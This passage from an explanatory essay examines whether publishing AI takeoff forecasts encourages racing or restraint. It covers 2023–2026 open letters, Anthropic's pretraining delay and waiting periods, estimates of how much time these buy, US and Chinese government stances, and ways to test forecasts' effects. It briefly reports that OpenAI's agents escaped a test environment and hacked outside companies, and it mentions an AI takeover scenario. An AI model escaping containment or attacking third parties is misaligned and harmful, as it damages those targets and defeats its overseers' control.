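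The founders' accounts are first-hand evidence of their motives, though founders have an interest in presenting those motives well. We cannot tell whether the race would be slower if they had stayed out, since others might have taken their place. Their accounts also count against the view that a forecast is harmless if it comes with a warning. These founders joined partly because of the danger, which they thought they could handle better than others would.

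### Calls to slow down

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked developers to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a conditional ban on superintelligence in its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral ban would help China, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

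In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, gave a similar warning in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace later, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

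The statement publicised the belief that a fast takeoff is possible, along with the dangers of one. OpenAI endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

It is hard to isolate the statement's effect because so much else happened that summer:

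| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden security flaws |
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies |
| July 28 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |

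The first three dates come from Axios and the last from Willison (2026). Altman said the hacking incident forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. By his account, an accident slowed a leading company, which the open letters of 2023 and 2025 had not done.

On September 3, the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety also called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders mentioned the hacking first but also quoted the employees' statement, which let him argue that the accident was part of a larger danger. Warnings and accidents may have the most effect together. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism before OpenAI disclosed the hacking, so that disclosure cannot explain all of the interest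 in slowing down.

### What Anthropic promised and did

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which appeared on the weekend of September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI incident suggested a more capable group of misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage. Amodei wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

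Amodei says that developments in AI changed his mind. Days before the essay appeared, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Tharp, 2026, *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*). The timing alone does not show that the two events are connected.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. He left limits on speed to later agreements among companies and governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most.

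By November 30, when Amodei published the second essay, evaluators had started work. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

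Anthropic began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also paused some model launches. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors would punish any company that slowed down.

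### How much time the measures gain

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*.

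Both may be right. Six weeks is a lot to give a rival that is three months behind. But Anthropic continues its other research during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff. In the next table, the automation estimates are Lifland's. The superintelligence estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model.

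| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

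Other critics want a complete stop. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In Anthropic's defence, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work.

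The commenter has a point, because the forecasts measure time rather than safety. If the employees who changed jobs make the next model much safer, the benefit could be greater than a few days' delay suggests. The forecasts also leave out any influence on other companies. Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that when one laboratory stops, others can stop more easily. If he is right, most of the benefit of Anthropic's delay would come from its effect on rivals.

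### How governments have responded

The two most recent US administrations do not fit the argument for silence very well. The Biden administration worried about a fast takeoff but also issued an order requiring AI companies to report on safety. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Several of his senior officials did not expect AGI soon, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration still declared a race for "global dominance" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

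A government can therefore race and loosen safety rules without believing in a fast takeoff. But the two administrations differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not show that such a belief makes governments careful.

Vice President JD Vance's case is closer to what advocates of silence fear. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The scenario had evidently not removed his fear of losing, but it may not have caused that fear either. In a Paris speech that February, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses, he had already presented AI as a struggle between democratic and authoritarian governments.

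In 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth almost explicitly accepted the trade-off in the models. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. *The Wall Street Journal* reported around the same time that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

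By late September there were some steps towards restraint. The White House had moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies had signed the White House Accord, which does not limit how fast they develop AI.

There is little public evidence that American talk of an AI race has changed China's official aims. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they invest far less than their American rivals.

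A secret project might not appear in official documents, but Transformer also finds no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to pool computing power, which a large project would need. Still, the evidence doesn't establish that China is indifferent to the race. Export controls have left Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, so a strategy of spreading useful applications through the economy may partly reflect what the available chips allow.

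Talk of an AI race can do harm even if it does not start one. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the US released its Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Whether to publicise forecasts

The case for saying less is strongest for claims about a rival. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each country treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives a similar warning. Someone who accepts this argument could stop saying that China is racing and still publish an estimate of how fast AI will improve.

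A broader argument for silence is that speakers cannot control which part of a forecast their listeners act on. Vance's answer shows that a warning about AI can lead directly to worry about China. The fission scientists of 1939 had a similar reason for secrecy, but their effort failed when one team refused to cooperate. Silence would be even harder to maintain now that more than a thousand employees have said publicly that automated AI research may be near.

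Others want to publicise forecasts that include the risks. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes the two endings of *AI 2027*. Safety measures lead to beneficial AI in the "Slowdown" ending, while AI takes over in the "Race" ending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that *AI 2027* predicts a race between the United States and China but does not endorse one.

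In his response to Amodei, Lifland proposes an alternative to racing. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. But an official who already thinks China is determined to race could skip the pause and the negotiations.

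Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI anyway, so he had less reason to worry that his essay would provoke them. If he was right, silence would only have left Americans less prepared, but if he was wrong, his essay could have helped cause the competition he predicted.

Amodei combines both messages. In July 2026, shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with his signature, he warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. In his November essay, he rejects a complete pause partly for that reason. He may well be sincere about both dangers, but a rival government could reasonably read the essay as a plan for the United States to slow down only as much as it can without losing its lead.

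The remaining position is to say everything publicly, because insiders already believe it. Companies are planning for automated research, and Biden's officials discussed the race with China more bluntly in private than in public. Staying silent would not change what these people expect, but would keep voters and legislators from questioning their plans. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

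Publishing evidence could also correct exaggerated forecasts. The think tank IFP says the July statement gave no specific justification for its claims. IFP found good evidence that AI was taking over more research tasks but mixed evidence that this was speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested faster growth, while Epoch AI's had shown none by August. IFP therefore recommends that companies share trends in automated research. Industry-wide trends would reveal less to rivals than figures for a single company.

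Staying quiet about takeoff speed might have been a serious option when only a few people thought about it. Now that the heads of AI companies discuss it in public essays, silence would mostly remove outsiders from the discussion, and they have less to gain commercially from describing AI development as a race.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Forecasts could encourage racing, encourage restraint or make little difference. Each possibility predicts a different pattern after a prominent forecast appears.

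| What to measure | If forecasts encourage racing | If forecasts encourage restraint | If forecasts matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | Readers become more afraid of losing | Readers become more afraid of haste | Readers and non-readers change their minds equally |
| Spending | Capability budgets rise most where leaders took the forecast seriously | Safety's share rises most in those places | Budgets follow revenue and the supply of chips |
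| Release schedules | Companies bring launches forward | Companies postpone launches | Dates follow technical progress and accidents |

The comparison with people who did not read the forecast is essential because AI spending has been rising for years, so an increase after a forecast would prove little by itself. People who choose to read about takeoffs may also differ from those who don't.

Researchers could avoid that problem by randomly assigning government staff to read a forecast alone, the same forecast with its dangers explained, or something unrelated, and then asking how they would divide a budget between speed and safety. The answers would show whether explaining the dangers leads readers to favor safety more, at least if they have not yet made up their minds. Board minutes and government memos would be better evidence about real decisions, especially any written before the people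 involved had a reason to defend their choices in public.

Other companies' responses to Anthropic's delay could also test Amodei's hope that restraint spreads. It would be supported if they postpone training runs they had already scheduled and cite Anthropic's example in their internal records. If they instead bring their own dates forward to take advantage of the delay, that would support the fear that a company which slows down alone only helps its rivals. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could record its planned dates before each announcement, but the test would need similar records from its competitors.
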